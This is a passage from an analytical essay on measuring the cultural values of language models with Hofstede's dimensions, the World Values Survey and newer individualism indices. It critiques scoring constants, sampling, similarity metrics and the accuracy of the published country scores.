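| Long-term orientation | 30.6 | 33.0 | 63.5 | 25.7 |
| Indulgence | 80.4 | 91.6 | 47.8 | 68.1 |

When GPT-5 answers as a French person, its scores are about 159 points from France's published scores and 75 from those of the United States. Uncertainty avoidance accounts for 47 of the 159 points. The dimensions are attractive because they show where the model's answers differ from the published scores, and so where they may be wrong.

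How much these distances mean depends on the constants. Luther and Brown chose each constant so that 50 falls halfway between the lowest and highest scores in their own results. On long-term orientation, the lowest score was −8.5, from DeepSeek-V3 as an American, and the highest was 108.5, from GPT-4.1 as an Iranian. Without GPT-4.1, the highest score would have been 80.5, and the same rule would have raised every other model's long-term orientation scores by 14 points. It would also have lowered their masculinity scores by about 12 points and their uncertainty avoidance scores by about 6, because GPT-4.1 had the lowest score on both. The same French answers from GPT-5 would then have been a total of 107 points from the United States instead of 75, and 163 from France instead of 159.

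*CulturePark* (2024), which fine-tunes models on simulated conversations between people of different cultures, has a related problem. Its researchers picked constants to anchor the models' answers to Hofstede's old data, then scored the models by their distance from the same data. Some of the closeness they measured therefore comes from their choice of constants.

The published scores wouldn't be a fair target even if the constants were perfect. Hofstede's warning about the Sharjah students applies here too, because a language model isn't matched with IBM employees from around 1970, or with anyone else. People who answer VSM 2013 don't reliably get scores close to the published ones either. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) found that country scores from three of the VSM 2013 scales correlated only weakly with other scores for the same dimensions.

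### Fifty runs are not fifty people

Luther and Brown treat the 50 runs for each model and country as a population. They wanted at least ten groups of at least 50 respondents each, and eight models and seven prompts gave them 56 groups. This nominally meets the manual's minimum.

But the minimum number of respondents is meant to average out differences between individuals, and fifty runs of one model don't come from fifty different people. Luther and Brown set the temperature to its maximum so that the answers would vary as they might among people, but temperature only makes the choice of words more random. If a model answers 2 on some runs and 3 on others, that isn't evidence that French people disagree.

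When the prompt named no country, all six of Llama 3.1's scores were exactly what whole-number averages would produce. It apparently gave the same 24 answers all 50 times, so the "population" was one respondent counted 50 times. Answers also barely varied in the smaller test, where GPT-4, answering as an American, gave the same answer to 21 of the 24 questions in all five runs.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) try to build something more like a population. They turn value profiles from real survey responses into descriptions of varied individuals, then combine the answers a model gives for each. This at least puts some human disagreement into the sample, although the model still has to predict how each person would answer.

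Another difficulty with calling the runs respondents is that VSM 2013 asks people about themselves, but Luther and Brown reworded some questions so that every model would reply. One now asks how often "the average person" feels nervous or tense. A model that answers this as an average person from Japan is describing Japanese people. Its answer may show cultural knowledge, but it doesn't show which values the model expresses by default.

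### Comparing differences instead

Luther and Brown could have made a better comparison with their data by comparing GPT-5's answers as a French person with its answers as an American. These two sets of answers are matched more closely than any two groups of nurses, because only the country in the prompt changes. Subtracting one set of scores from the other also removes the constants, whatever their values.

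In the table above, GPT-5's French power distance score is 47 points higher than its American one. The published gap is 28 points, so GPT-5 gets the direction right but exaggerates the difference. It also gets the direction right on masculinity, indulgence and uncertainty avoidance, though its gap on uncertainty avoidance is under 7 points and the published one is 40. It gets the direction wrong on individualism and long-term orientation.

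Doing the same for all eight models gives 48 comparisons between France and the United States. The models' scores differ in the same direction as the published scores in 20, differ in the opposite direction in 19, and are tied in nine, which is about what guessing would produce. Six of the eight models put France below the United States on power distance, where the published scores put it well above. So the strange French result isn't just a product of the constants, although the fault could as easily be in the published French scores as in the models.

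For Japan, by contrast, the models get the direction right in 37 of the 48 comparisons with the United States and wrong in only eight, half of them on masculinity, where Japan's published score is very high. Yet Luther and Brown list Japan among the countries that models had trouble with, because the total distance for the eight models was large, at 1,355 points against 1,489 for France. Measured by distance, the two countries seem about equally hard, but the models reproduce the direction of Japan's published differences from the United States fairly well and France's hardly at all.

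Six countries are also a much better test of ranking than three regions, because they can be ordered in 720 ways instead of six. On individualism, DeepSeek-V3.1 puts 12 of the 15 pairs of countries in the published order, a tau of 0.6. A random order would do at least that well about 7 per cent of the time. One such result is weak evidence, but a handful would be much stronger evidence than the averages from three regions.

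None of this helps with a model's default answers. When a prompt doesn't mention a country, there is no second group to subtract, so the scores can only be compared with the published list. The finding that five models are "closest to the United States" therefore depends on the constants, unlike the comparisons between prompts. It may well be true, but Hofstede's questionnaire is a poor way to establish it.

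### Debates and advice in place of the questionnaire

People rarely ask a chatbot to rate the importance of job security from 1 to 5. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* argues that surveys with such questions miss how people use AI, since values usually appear indirectly in open-ended writing. Some researchers have therefore dropped Hofstede's questions but kept his dimensions.

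Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, collected 281 statements from Kialo, a website for structured debates. Each statement has a label from −2 to 2 for every dimension it relates to. For example, agreeing that "unpaid internships should be banned" counts towards low power distance, and disagreeing counts towards high. The researchers gave the statements in English to two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and in Chinese to two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. All four date from 2025 or earlier and are older than the GPT-5 that Luther and Brown tested, so neither study shows how 2026 models would do.

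The main finding was that models reflect the culture of the country where they were made. On all six dimensions, the Chinese models differed from the American ones in the same direction as Chinese people differ from Americans in the published scores. If each direction were a coin toss, all six would match one time in 64.

However, this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed. Leaving out the statements they agreed on makes the difference look much larger, though it doesn't determine its direction. With all the relevant statements included, the average power distance was −0.10 for GPT-4.1, −0.52 for Llama 3, −0.43 for DeepSeek and −0.04 for Qwen. On average, the American and Chinese pairs differ by less than 0.1, while the two models from each country differ by about 0.4. DeepSeek also scored as the most indulgent of the four, contrary to what the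 Chinese score predicts. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and Qwen may reflect different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture. That could be so, but it's then hard to see what result would count as not Chinese.

*Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* gave GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen culturally sensitive scenarios and reports a clearer split, with the Western models more individualist and direct and the Chinese ones more collectivist. It also found that GPT-4 changed its style when prompted in Chinese, whereas in the debate study switching languages made little difference on most dimensions. The conclusion about DeepSeek seems to depend on the test used.

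The labels are a weak point of the debate study because the four models being tested assigned them, and people checked only a sample of 56 statements. The checkers mostly agreed about which dimensions a statement concerned, but their own labels for power distance, individualism and masculinity differed by more than a point on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. More seriously, nobody asked people in China and the United States about unpaid internships, so it is unknown whether their answers would follow the same pattern as their answers to Hofstede's questions. The debate statements are linked to his dimensions only by what the definitions seem to imply, and his own questions show that this can be unreliable.

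*CDEval* (2023), an early benchmark built on the six dimensions, has a similar weakness. It scored GPT-4 especially high on uncertainty avoidance in wellness questions because the model's advice was cautious. But a developer may train a model to be cautious about health for reasons unrelated to any country's culture.

The advice study by Kharchenko and colleagues most closely resembles how people use language models. They wrote 50 requests for advice on each of five dimensions, using GPT-3.5 to help with four of the dimensions, and gave the requests to five models. In one request, the user can take a medicine that protects a vulnerable family but causes constant pain and nausea. Taking it counts as the collectivist choice and refusing it as the individualist one, and the prompt forbids the model to offer both sides. The models answered either as people from 36 countries or in a language closely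 tied to each country.

A model that follows the dimensions should give individualist advice more often for countries with higher individualism scores. When the prompt named a country, the correlation between score and advice ranged from 0.18 for Llama 3 to 0.46 for Cohere's Command R+. For long-term orientation, the correlations were close to zero for all five models. The only strong correlation that Kharchenko and colleagues report is 0.71, for GPT-4o on individualism in widely used languages. They conclude that models can often identify which countries hold which values but don't consistently reflect those values in their advice.

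They regard that as a failure because they believe a model should adapt its advice to the country's score. This standard goes well beyond describing cultures. In the medicine case, a model would have to tell people from collectivist countries more often than people from individualist ones to put up with daily pain. A model that gave both groups the same advice might still be able to report the scores accurately.

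Naming the country may still be the better method for matching a group. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that stating a cultural perspective brought models closer to people's answers than switching the language did, and that doing both was no better than stating the perspective in English.

Kharchenko and colleagues also fault the models for treating Japan as collectivist and the United States as individualist, since the two countries have similar individualism scores. They took their scores from the website of Hofstede Insights, now The Culture Factor, where the American score had dropped to 60. Luther and Brown's distances use the older scores, 91 for the United States and 46 for Japan. A model that describes Americans as much more individualist than the Japanese is therefore wrong by the website's scores but right by the older ones.

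## How accurate are the country scores?

The two American scores for individualism, 91 and 60, came out of a long argument over whether Hofstede's figures were ever accurate. Some reviewers ridiculed his 1980 book when it appeared. The best-known attack is Brendan McSweeney's *Hofstede's Identification of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002), subtitled "A Triumph of Faith - A Failure of Analysis". Human Relations published it and a reply from Hofstede, who found McSweeney's style "unnecessarily abrasive". The journal then declared the exchange closed.

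### McSweeney's objections and Hofstede's replies

McSweeney argued that a survey of IBM employees could measure national cultures only if certain assumptions were true, and that Hofstede had made these assumptions without establishing them.

Hofstede's country scores depend partly on the assumption that IBM's staff could represent a nation. McSweeney objected that matching people by employer and job works only if the company and the occupation influence people in the same way everywhere. Some samples were also small. Komisarof and Akaliyski report in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (2025) that a country needed eight respondents in each of four job categories, 32 people in all, to qualify for the 1980 book. In 2001 Hofstede relaxed the rule and added ten countries with 56 to 132 respondents each.

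Hofstede replied that the samples had to be equivalent to one another but not typical of their countries. He is right in principle, but IBM's samples may not have been equivalent. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that a middle-class person in France is close to the national average, while the Indian middle class makes up roughly the top 5 per cent of the population. Suppose IBM's French staff were 5 points more individualist than the average French person, and its Indian staff 25 points more individualist than the average Indian (both figures are invented). The survey would then make India look 20 points closer to France than it is. This kind of distortion may explain why Hofstede's scores make India more individualist than Argentina or Greece, a result that puzzled later researchers. McSweeney's argument was stronger than Hofstede's, at least for countries where IBM's employees were an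 elite.

Another assumption was that answers to a questionnaire reveal a culture. McSweeney argued that average answers can differ between countries for many reasons, and that IBM's employees knew their managers would act on the results. Hofstede agreed that surveys shouldn't be the only way to study culture. But he said that McSweeney's objection, if correct, would apply to every cross-cultural survey, including Schwartz's, which may be true but doesn't show that the objection is wrong.

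Hofstede's better answer was that his scores predicted things outside IBM, and he complained that McSweeney had ignored this evidence. The 1980 book listed about 90 significant correlations between the scores and outside data, such as national income per head and the share of their budgets that rich countries spent on foreign aid. Some of the outside data came from representative samples of whole populations.

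A long list of correlations is hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons failed. Still, the correlations support Hofstede's view that the answers reflect more than office life at IBM, which alone would be unlikely to correlate with so much else. It is less clear what else the answers reflect, because a score that correlates with national income might measure a culture that produces wealth, a culture that results from wealth, or just wealth. Hofstede himself said that the correlations didn't settle questions of cause. McSweeney (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, later tested a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to demonstrate the scores' predictive power. Using evidence from different places and periods, he concluded that the scores neither explained nor predicted anything in that case.

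McSweeney also doubted that a handful of dimensions could capture a national culture, since a survey can only reveal dimensions that its questions touch on. *Cultures and Persons* makes the same point about the IBM questions, which came from an in-house morale survey rather than a theory of culture, so nobody can be sure they cover the most important differences. But Hofstede never said his list was complete, and he invited others to propose more dimensions, provided that each was conceptually and statistically independent of the existing ones and correlated with suitable outside measures. He had already accepted one from Bond's survey of Chinese values.

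Hofstede does better on completeness, but power distance would have failed the statistical half of his own test if it had been proposed as a new dimension, because it correlates closely with individualism across countries. Hofstede acknowledged this correlation in 1991 and kept the two dimensions separate on conceptual grounds.

Hofstede also had a good answer to McSweeney's charge that he believed in "a mono-causal link between national cultures and actions within nations". He said that in many practical cases economics, politics or institutions explain events better than culture does, and that researchers need culture only to explain what remains.

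The scores also rest on old data. Hofstede assumed that the differences between countries had roots centuries old, and he said that recent replications showed no loss of validity. But he conceded that replications usually confirmed most of the dimensions, not all, and that different replications confirmed different ones. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the replications did not consistently confirm all four dimensions. Only new surveys could show whether the scores still hold.

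### Testing the current questionnaire

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested the individualism, power distance and indulgence scales, three of the six in VSM 2013. They used answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries, collected in 2019 and 2020 for a study of how people respond when someone breaks a norm. About four fifths of the respondents were students. Every country had well over 50 respondents, the number Gerlach and Eriksson say the manual recommends.

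They first checked whether the four questions in each scale belong together, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has *k* questions, and the average correlation between pairs of questions is *r*, then (with the answers standardised)

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Here the correlations are between country averages. If the averages for all four questions rise and fall in proportion from country to country, *r* and alpha are both 1. If the questions are unrelated, both are 0. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation of about 0.37. The table shows the alphas Gerlach and Eriksson found, the average correlations the formula implies, and how well each scale's results agreed with the published country scores.

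| Scale | Alpha | Implied average correlation | Correlation with published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

Answers to the four individualism questions are practically uncorrelated. Answers to the power distance questions tend to be negatively correlated, so adding them up cancels part of whatever each question measures.

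Paul Spector and colleagues had already found poor alphas, some of them negative, when they tested the 1994 version of the questionnaire in 23 countries. Hofstede replied that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scales must be reliable, and that Spector's samples may have been badly matched. Gerlach and Eriksson's data allow a check on both defences. When they kept only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, a much better matched group, the alphas were still just 0.13, −0.34 and 0.37. The country scores from the new questionnaire also agreed poorly with the published ones. None of the three scales came close to a correlation of 0.60, the threshold Gerlach and Eriksson adopted for two measures of the same thing.

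The students' answers probably failed to reproduce Hofstede's patterns because of his questions, not because of who the students were. Although they were young people in big cities, they did reproduce another known pattern of national differences. Their answers to questions about autonomy correlated at 0.65 with those of nationally representative samples in 46 countries.

The published scores came from different questions, so these results don't show that the scores are wrong. Only one of the four current power distance questions resembles an original, the one about whether firms should avoid giving anyone two bosses. Its correlation with the published scores was 0.54, by far the highest of the four. The original three-question power distance scale had an alpha of 0.84, and the original six-question individualism scale had 0.77. But Hofstede picked those questions from a much longer questionnaire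 after seeing the answers, which would tend to make the scales look more consistent than they were.

Evidence on the published scores is mixed. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a review in which Vas Taras and colleagues combined many earlier replications. The replications matched Hofstede's scores fairly closely, but the match had weakened over time. It may also have been overstated, since studies that failed to reproduce the scores may have been harder to publish. Hofstede's claim that his scores had lost no validity now looks too confident.

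### Three sets of scores

Three versions of a country's score, all connected with Hofstede's name, are available today. Komisarof and Akaliyski trace them to a dispute about how much of the old model to keep.

In 2015 the consultancy now called The Culture Factor ran a large new survey with money from the advertising company MediaCom. Minkov and Hofstede began using the results to revise the model, but they disagreed about how far the changes should go, and Minkov continued separately. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), Minkov wrote that the original model "rests partly on faith", which is close to what McSweeney had said fifteen years earlier.

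Minkov's revised model has only two dimensions. One is a new version of individualism that incorporates power distance. The other, flexibility versus monumentalism, replaces long-term orientation and contrasts cultures that value adaptability and self-improvement with cultures that value pride and a fixed sense of self. Minkov and Anneli Kaasa later extended the scores to 102 countries.

| Dimension | Hofstede's own website | The Culture Factor | Revised Minkov-Hofstede model |
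|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Original scores | Minkov and Kaasa's scores | Redefined |
| Power distance | Original scores | Original scores | Merged with individualism |
| Masculinity | Original scores | Original scores, new name | Dropped |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Original scores | Original scores | Dropped |
| Long-term orientation | Scores from the World Values Survey | Minkov and Kaasa's flexibility scores, old name | Redefined as flexibility |
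| Indulgence | Scores from the World Values Survey | Same as Hofstede's | Left out |

Geert Hofstede died in 2020, and his son Gert Jan now runs the website that keeps the scores his father accepted. Gert Jan has told Komisarof and Akaliyski that the revised model shouldn't carry the family name. The Culture Factor's profile combines individualism scores that Geert Hofstede never accepted with four dimensions that Minkov has removed from his model, so neither man endorsed it as a whole. It also includes 15 more countries, whose scores come from small studies or experts' estimates.

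### Why the American score fell

On 16 October 2023, the company replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation. The American individualism score dropped to 60, and Japan's rose from 46 to 62.

The Culture Factor suggests two possible explanations for the American drop. One is that inequality has risen in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, which now rank among the most individualist. The other is that the original American score may have been too high, because the IBM sample was mostly white, while the new survey represented ethnic groups in line with the census. White Americans still give more individualist answers than Hispanic Americans.

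The old and new scores come from completely different questions, though both explanations treat them as measurements of the same thing. Hofstede scored individualism from what people wanted in a job. Wanting free time, freedom and challenge raised a country's score, while wanting training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills lowered it. Minkov, Dutt and colleagues asked 52,974 people in 56 countries seven new questions for *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (2017). Each question offered two opposite statements and a middle option. The individualist choices included breaking useless laws, seldom observing religious rules, not wanting to be a boss and having no use for fame.

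One of the seven items contrasts avoiding conflict with being willing to argue with people of one's own rank. This is closer to the problem of the coworker in Seoul than anything in Hofstede's questionnaire. Another item counts punctuality as individualist, on the theory that being late shows less concern for outsiders. Minkov, Dutt and colleagues admit that they didn't convincingly measure this part of collectivism, favouring one's own group over others.

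Under this definition, it isn't surprising that the United States scores lower. Minkov and his co-authors pointed to its relatively high religiosity, its death penalty, its continuing arguments over abortion and gay rights, and its weak welfare system. They reason that where the state provides little welfare, people depend on their families and owe them loyalty in return. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that many Americans would draw the opposite conclusion, because to them individualism means low taxes and looking after oneself. We can't tell from the 31-point fall how much Americans changed between 1970 and 2015, because the people sampled and the meaning of "individualism" changed as well.

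The new scores also have a technical weakness, because they combine two methods that don't agree exactly. The scores for 55 countries come from the seven questions. For the other 47, Minkov and Kaasa used three World Values Survey questions about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The most individualist country in the world is the Netherlands according to the seven questions, but it would be Sweden according to the World Values Survey questions.

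Citing the company's website may also not be enough to identify which scores a researcher used. *Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being*, which combines the results of many psychological studies, lists scores "as of 2023" from the site, with 91 for the United States. That must be from the older set, because the site showed 60 at the end of that year. A technical error brought the older scores back in the first week of March 2025, and a legacy version of The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool* still displays them.

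### The 2025 index

In December 2025 Akaliyski and Minkov, with the psychologist Vivian Vignoles and the political scientist Christian Welzel, published a further replacement in *Individualism–collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2026). They used nationally representative data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to score 102 countries and territories, home to about 88 per cent of the world's people. They define individualism as freedom rather than conformity, tolerance of differences rather than exclusion, and equality rather than discrimination.

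The index combines six groups of questions, which cover the qualities parents want in children, traditional duties, beliefs about equality, trust in strangers compared with trust in family and neighbours, attitudes to neighbours who are different from oneself, and attitudes to matters such as divorce. The groups are far more consistent with one another than the questions in VSM 2013 are. According to the study's online supplementary materials, one underlying scale accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among the six groups in the latest survey wave and 69 per cent in the previous one. Ten of the 102 countries lacked data from the latest wave, so the researchers predicted their answers from other results.

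*New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025) reports a gap of only 2.2 points between the United States and Japan on this 100-point index. Sweden is the most individualist country, at 75.7, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar are the most collectivist. Compared with the newer data, Hofstede's scores overstate individualism by 27 points in English-speaking Western countries and collectivism by 22 points in East Asia.

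These figures count as errors in Hofstede's scores only if the newer data are closer to the truth. The best evidence for that comes from comparing the rival measures with each other. The supplement lists correlations across 37 countries for Hofstede's individualism index and four alternatives: Minkov's index, a combination of indices from the World Values Survey, GLOBE's measure, and Schwartz's scale from embeddedness to autonomy.

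| | Hofstede | Minkov | World Values Survey | GLOBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkov | 0.74 | | | |
| World Values Survey | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| GLOBE | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.83 | |
| Schwartz | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Hofstede's index correlates with the four alternatives at between 0.70 and 0.79, while the alternatives correlate with each other at between 0.81 and 0.92. The alternatives aren't fully independent, since Minkov borrowed ideas from Schwartz, but their respondents ranged from GLOBE's managers to whole populations. Since such different measures agree more closely with each other than with Hofstede's older index, his is probably the less accurate one.

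Hofstede himself tested his scores by how well they predicted outside data, and the new index also does better on that test. The supplement compares the two in the same set of countries on 28 indicators, including corruption, life expectancy and the rule of law. The new index correlates more strongly with all 28. For corruption, for example, the correlation is 0.87, against 0.69 for Hofstede's scores.

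The 28 wins out of 28 are less decisive than they seem, because most of the indicators are higher in rich, stable countries, and the new index correlates at 0.86 with income per head across 52 countries. Income alone would probably predict many of the 28 quite well. Akaliyski and colleagues argue that security and prosperity encourage individualism, and if so, we should expect a strong correlation. But anyone who wondered whether Hofstede's scores measured culture or wealth has more reason to wonder the same about the new index.

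### Are Japan and the United States really alike?

Several other studies had already put Japan and the United States close together. Japan is slightly more autonomous than the United States on Schwartz's scale and slightly more collectivist on GLOBE's. Even on Hofstede's scores, Japan ranked around the middle of 76 countries and regions. Its reputation as the opposite of America owes a good deal to his 2001 book, whose chapter on individualism mentions Japan 40 times, nearly always as an example of collectivism.

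Komisarof and Akaliyski say in their article that they disagree about how collectivist Japan is. Komisarof, an American who has lived in Japan for 27 years, thinks it is clearly more collectivist than the United States. Akaliyski, an Eastern European who has lived in Japan and seven other countries, finds it much more individualist than people assume.

Much of their disagreement comes from which groups they count. Minkov's approach concentrates on groups that people are born into, such as extended families and religions. These have become less important in Japan, so its individualism score rises. But many Japanese people are strongly attached to their companies and university clubs, which can demand as much loyalty and conformity as a clan does elsewhere. If those groups count, Japan should score as more collectivist. No survey can settle which definition is correct, but Komisarof's seems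 more useful for advice about office life because Minkov's leaves out companies.

### The same model against three references

Suppose a language model scores 62 on individualism and, leaving aside the problem of constants, that its score is on the same scale as the countries' scores. On the 2025 index, Great Britain scores 69.4 and the United States scores 61.9, which is 7.5 points lower. Japan is 2.2 points from the United States, so its score must be either 59.7 or 64.1, depending on which of the two countries scores higher.

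| Reference | United States | Japan | Model's distance from the United States | Model's distance from Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's scores | 91 | 46 | 29 | 16 |
| The Culture Factor since October 2023 | 60 | 62 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 index | 61.9 | 59.7 or 64.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 or 2.1 |

Using Hofstede's scores, a researcher would report that the model is closer to Japan and much less individualist than the United States. Using either newer set, the researcher couldn't tell which country the model resembles, because a gap of two points is too small to matter.

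The country closest to a model can depend on which country scores are used. On Hofstede's scores, a model that scores 80 on individualism is 11 points from the United States and 34 from Japan, so it looks American. On the 2025 index, the same answers put it about 18 points above the United States, and the nearest country is Sweden. This matters for the studies that found models "closest to the United States", because those that used the older scores compared models with a US score of 91.

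### What survives the criticism

Hofstede's central idea about individualism has held up better than his scores for individual countries. Across 58 countries, his scores correlate at 0.75 with Minkov's, even though the surveys were decades apart and asked different people different questions. That correlation would be very hard to explain if the IBM survey had captured only the peculiarities of IBM, as McSweeney's argument would allow. The correlation also gives some support to Hofstede's view that countries' relative positions stay roughly the same for a long time.

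Hofstede's defence of narrow samples also looks stronger now. GLOBE's managers and Schwartz's teachers and students were not typical of their nations, yet both sets of results agree closely with those from representative samples. This suggests that Hofstede's main mistake may have been his questions, which were about jobs, rather than his sample of employees.

The broad geographic pattern of individualism has changed, however. In the newer results the main contrast runs from north to south, with north-western Europe at the individualist end and much of Africa, the Middle East and South Asia at the other. Some odd results have disappeared, such as Hungary's place as the most individualist country in Europe after Britain. Large differences, like the one between Sweden and Bangladesh, appear in all the newer indices, but small ones depend on which questions are asked. Komisarof and Akaliyski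 advise readers to treat any national score as a range.

Minkov and Kaasa tried to reproduce Hofstede's model in 47 countries using his own methods. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (2021), they advise researchers and managers to reconsider using uncertainty avoidance and masculinity at all, though the revised versions of individualism and long-term orientation replicated well. Some research still uses the original scores. *The Relevance of Culture*, a study of political trust, relies on Hofstede's individualism scores and cites their many replications. A researcher using those scores can switch to a newer index and see whether the conclusion changes. Nobody has produced a comparable replacement for uncertainty avoidance or masculinity, so an AI test that grades models on all six dimensions has no good reference for those two.

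## Can national survey answers serve as the reference?

Researchers can also skip dimension scores and compare a model's answers with people's survey answers one question at a time. If 60 per cent of a national sample agree with a statement and 40 per cent disagree, the reference is that 60–40 split.

Most of these tests rely on the World Values Survey. Its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, has about 250 questions. *Self-Alignment* (2024) adapts them for language models and lists topics including happiness, trust, corruption, migration and religion. Because the samples are nationally representative, a result can describe a country without comparison to other countries, unlike a Hofstede score. The European Values Study asks many of the same questions, and researchers often merge the two surveys.

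### Scoring a model against a divided country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built an early test of this kind in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from international surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They put the questions to one model from Anthropic, their employer, and compared the probability the model assigned to each option with the share of respondents in each country who chose that option.

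Their measure of similarity is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the country's shares *p*, the model's probabilities *q*, and the average of the two *m*. The distance is

√( ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*) ),

where Σ means adding up over the options. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no option in common.

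Suppose a country splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, and a model always answers yes, as the majority does. Then *p* is (0.6, 0.4), *q* is (1, 0) and *m* is (0.8, 0.2). The country's sum is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.151. The model's sum is log(1/0.8), or about 0.322. The average of the two sums is about 0.236, and its square root is about 0.486, so the similarity is about 0.51.

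Another model answers yes 40 per cent of the time and no 60 per cent, so it gets the majority wrong. But here *m* is (0.5, 0.5), both sums are about 0.029, and the distance is only 0.17, which gives a similarity of 0.83.

| How often the model says yes | Similarity to a country that splits 60–40 |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.51 |
| 60 per cent | 1.00 |
| 50 per cent | 0.91 |
| 40 per cent | 0.83 |
| Never | 0.37 |

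A model therefore raises its score more by spreading its answers than by favouring the more common one. A model that answers by coin toss, using no information about the country, scores 0.91. The model that always says yes would score higher in a country where 90% of people also say yes, but still only 0.77. A model may appear close to a country partly because both give similarly one-sided answers.

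A different measure can reverse the models' ranking. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reduces a model's repeated replies to the most common one and compares it with each respondent's answer. On a yes-or-no question, its formula gives 1 for a match and 0.5 for a mismatch. The model that always says yes would average 0.8 across the 60–40 country. The model that says yes 40 per cent of the time would count as a "no" and average 0.7. Neither measure is mistaken, since the first shows whether a model's replies vary as people's do and the second shows how close its usual reply is to each person's answer.

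When Durmus and colleagues did not name a country in the prompt, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was also much more certain than people were. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans and 83 per cent of Russians chose it.

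Naming a country generally brought the model's answers closer to that country's survey answers, but sometimes produced a caricature. About 31 per cent of Russians said sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42 per cent said it is acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 per cent and "acceptable" 0.5 per cent. When the questions were in Russian but didn't name Russia, the model's answers were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

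One reply to one user probably cannot match a distribution. Durmus and colleagues compared probabilities, which users don't see. If a model drew its replies at random in the right proportions, some Russians who asked about sex before marriage would read that it is wrong and others that it is fine, and neither group would be told that other Russians disagree. The proportions matter over millions of conversations, because a model that always sides with the majority could make opinion more uniform, a risk that worried Durmus and colleagues. But a single user would learn more from a reply that described the split, which requires cultural knowledge rather than alignment.

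### Models on the Inglehart-Welzel map

Other researchers summarise the survey before making comparisons. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel chose ten questions from the World Values Survey to place countries on a map. Eight concern happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indices that each combine several choices, one about national priorities and one about the qualities people want in children.

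The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and subjective well-being. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, to secular-rational values.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the map in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation. This gave each respondent two coordinates, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates. The two coordinates capture 39 per cent of the variation in the ten answers. The map is easy to read, but it discards most of the detail that makes survey answers attractive as a reference, including the disagreement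 within each country.

They then asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten questions and added the models' positions to a map of 107 countries and territories. All five models were on the self-expression side, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

The prompt told each model to answer as "an average human being" or a close variant such as "a typical person". An accurate answer would be near the middle of the map. So the test can't show whether GPT-4o's Finnish position reflects its own default values or a mistaken idea of what the average human being thinks.

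Cultural prompting reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the countries from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought the model closer to 71 per cent of them. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but telling the model to be Finnish increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Tao and colleagues recommend cultural prompting as an easy and flexible remedy, but warn that it does not always work.

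### Does a language bring its speakers' values?

A user's prompt shows what language they write in, but usually not their nationality. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that are better at a language also come closer to the values of its speakers. They prompted nine models in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. The models came from Google's Gemma family, the research institute AI2's OLMo family and OpenAI's GPT series.

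The researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to report their replies, so that a single response could contain a distribution of opinions. Another model labelled each imagined reply as for, against or neither. The score was the share in favour, leaving out replies labelled neither, so seven for, one against and two neither gave 7/8, or 0.875. They then checked how well these scores correlated, across topics, with the shares of real people in favour.

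Greater skill in a language did not consistently bring a closer match to its speakers' values. As skill increased, the match improved in all four languages for Gemma models, but only in Danish and Dutch for OLMo models. For OpenAI's models, the match got worse in English and Portuguese and showed no clear change in Danish or Dutch.

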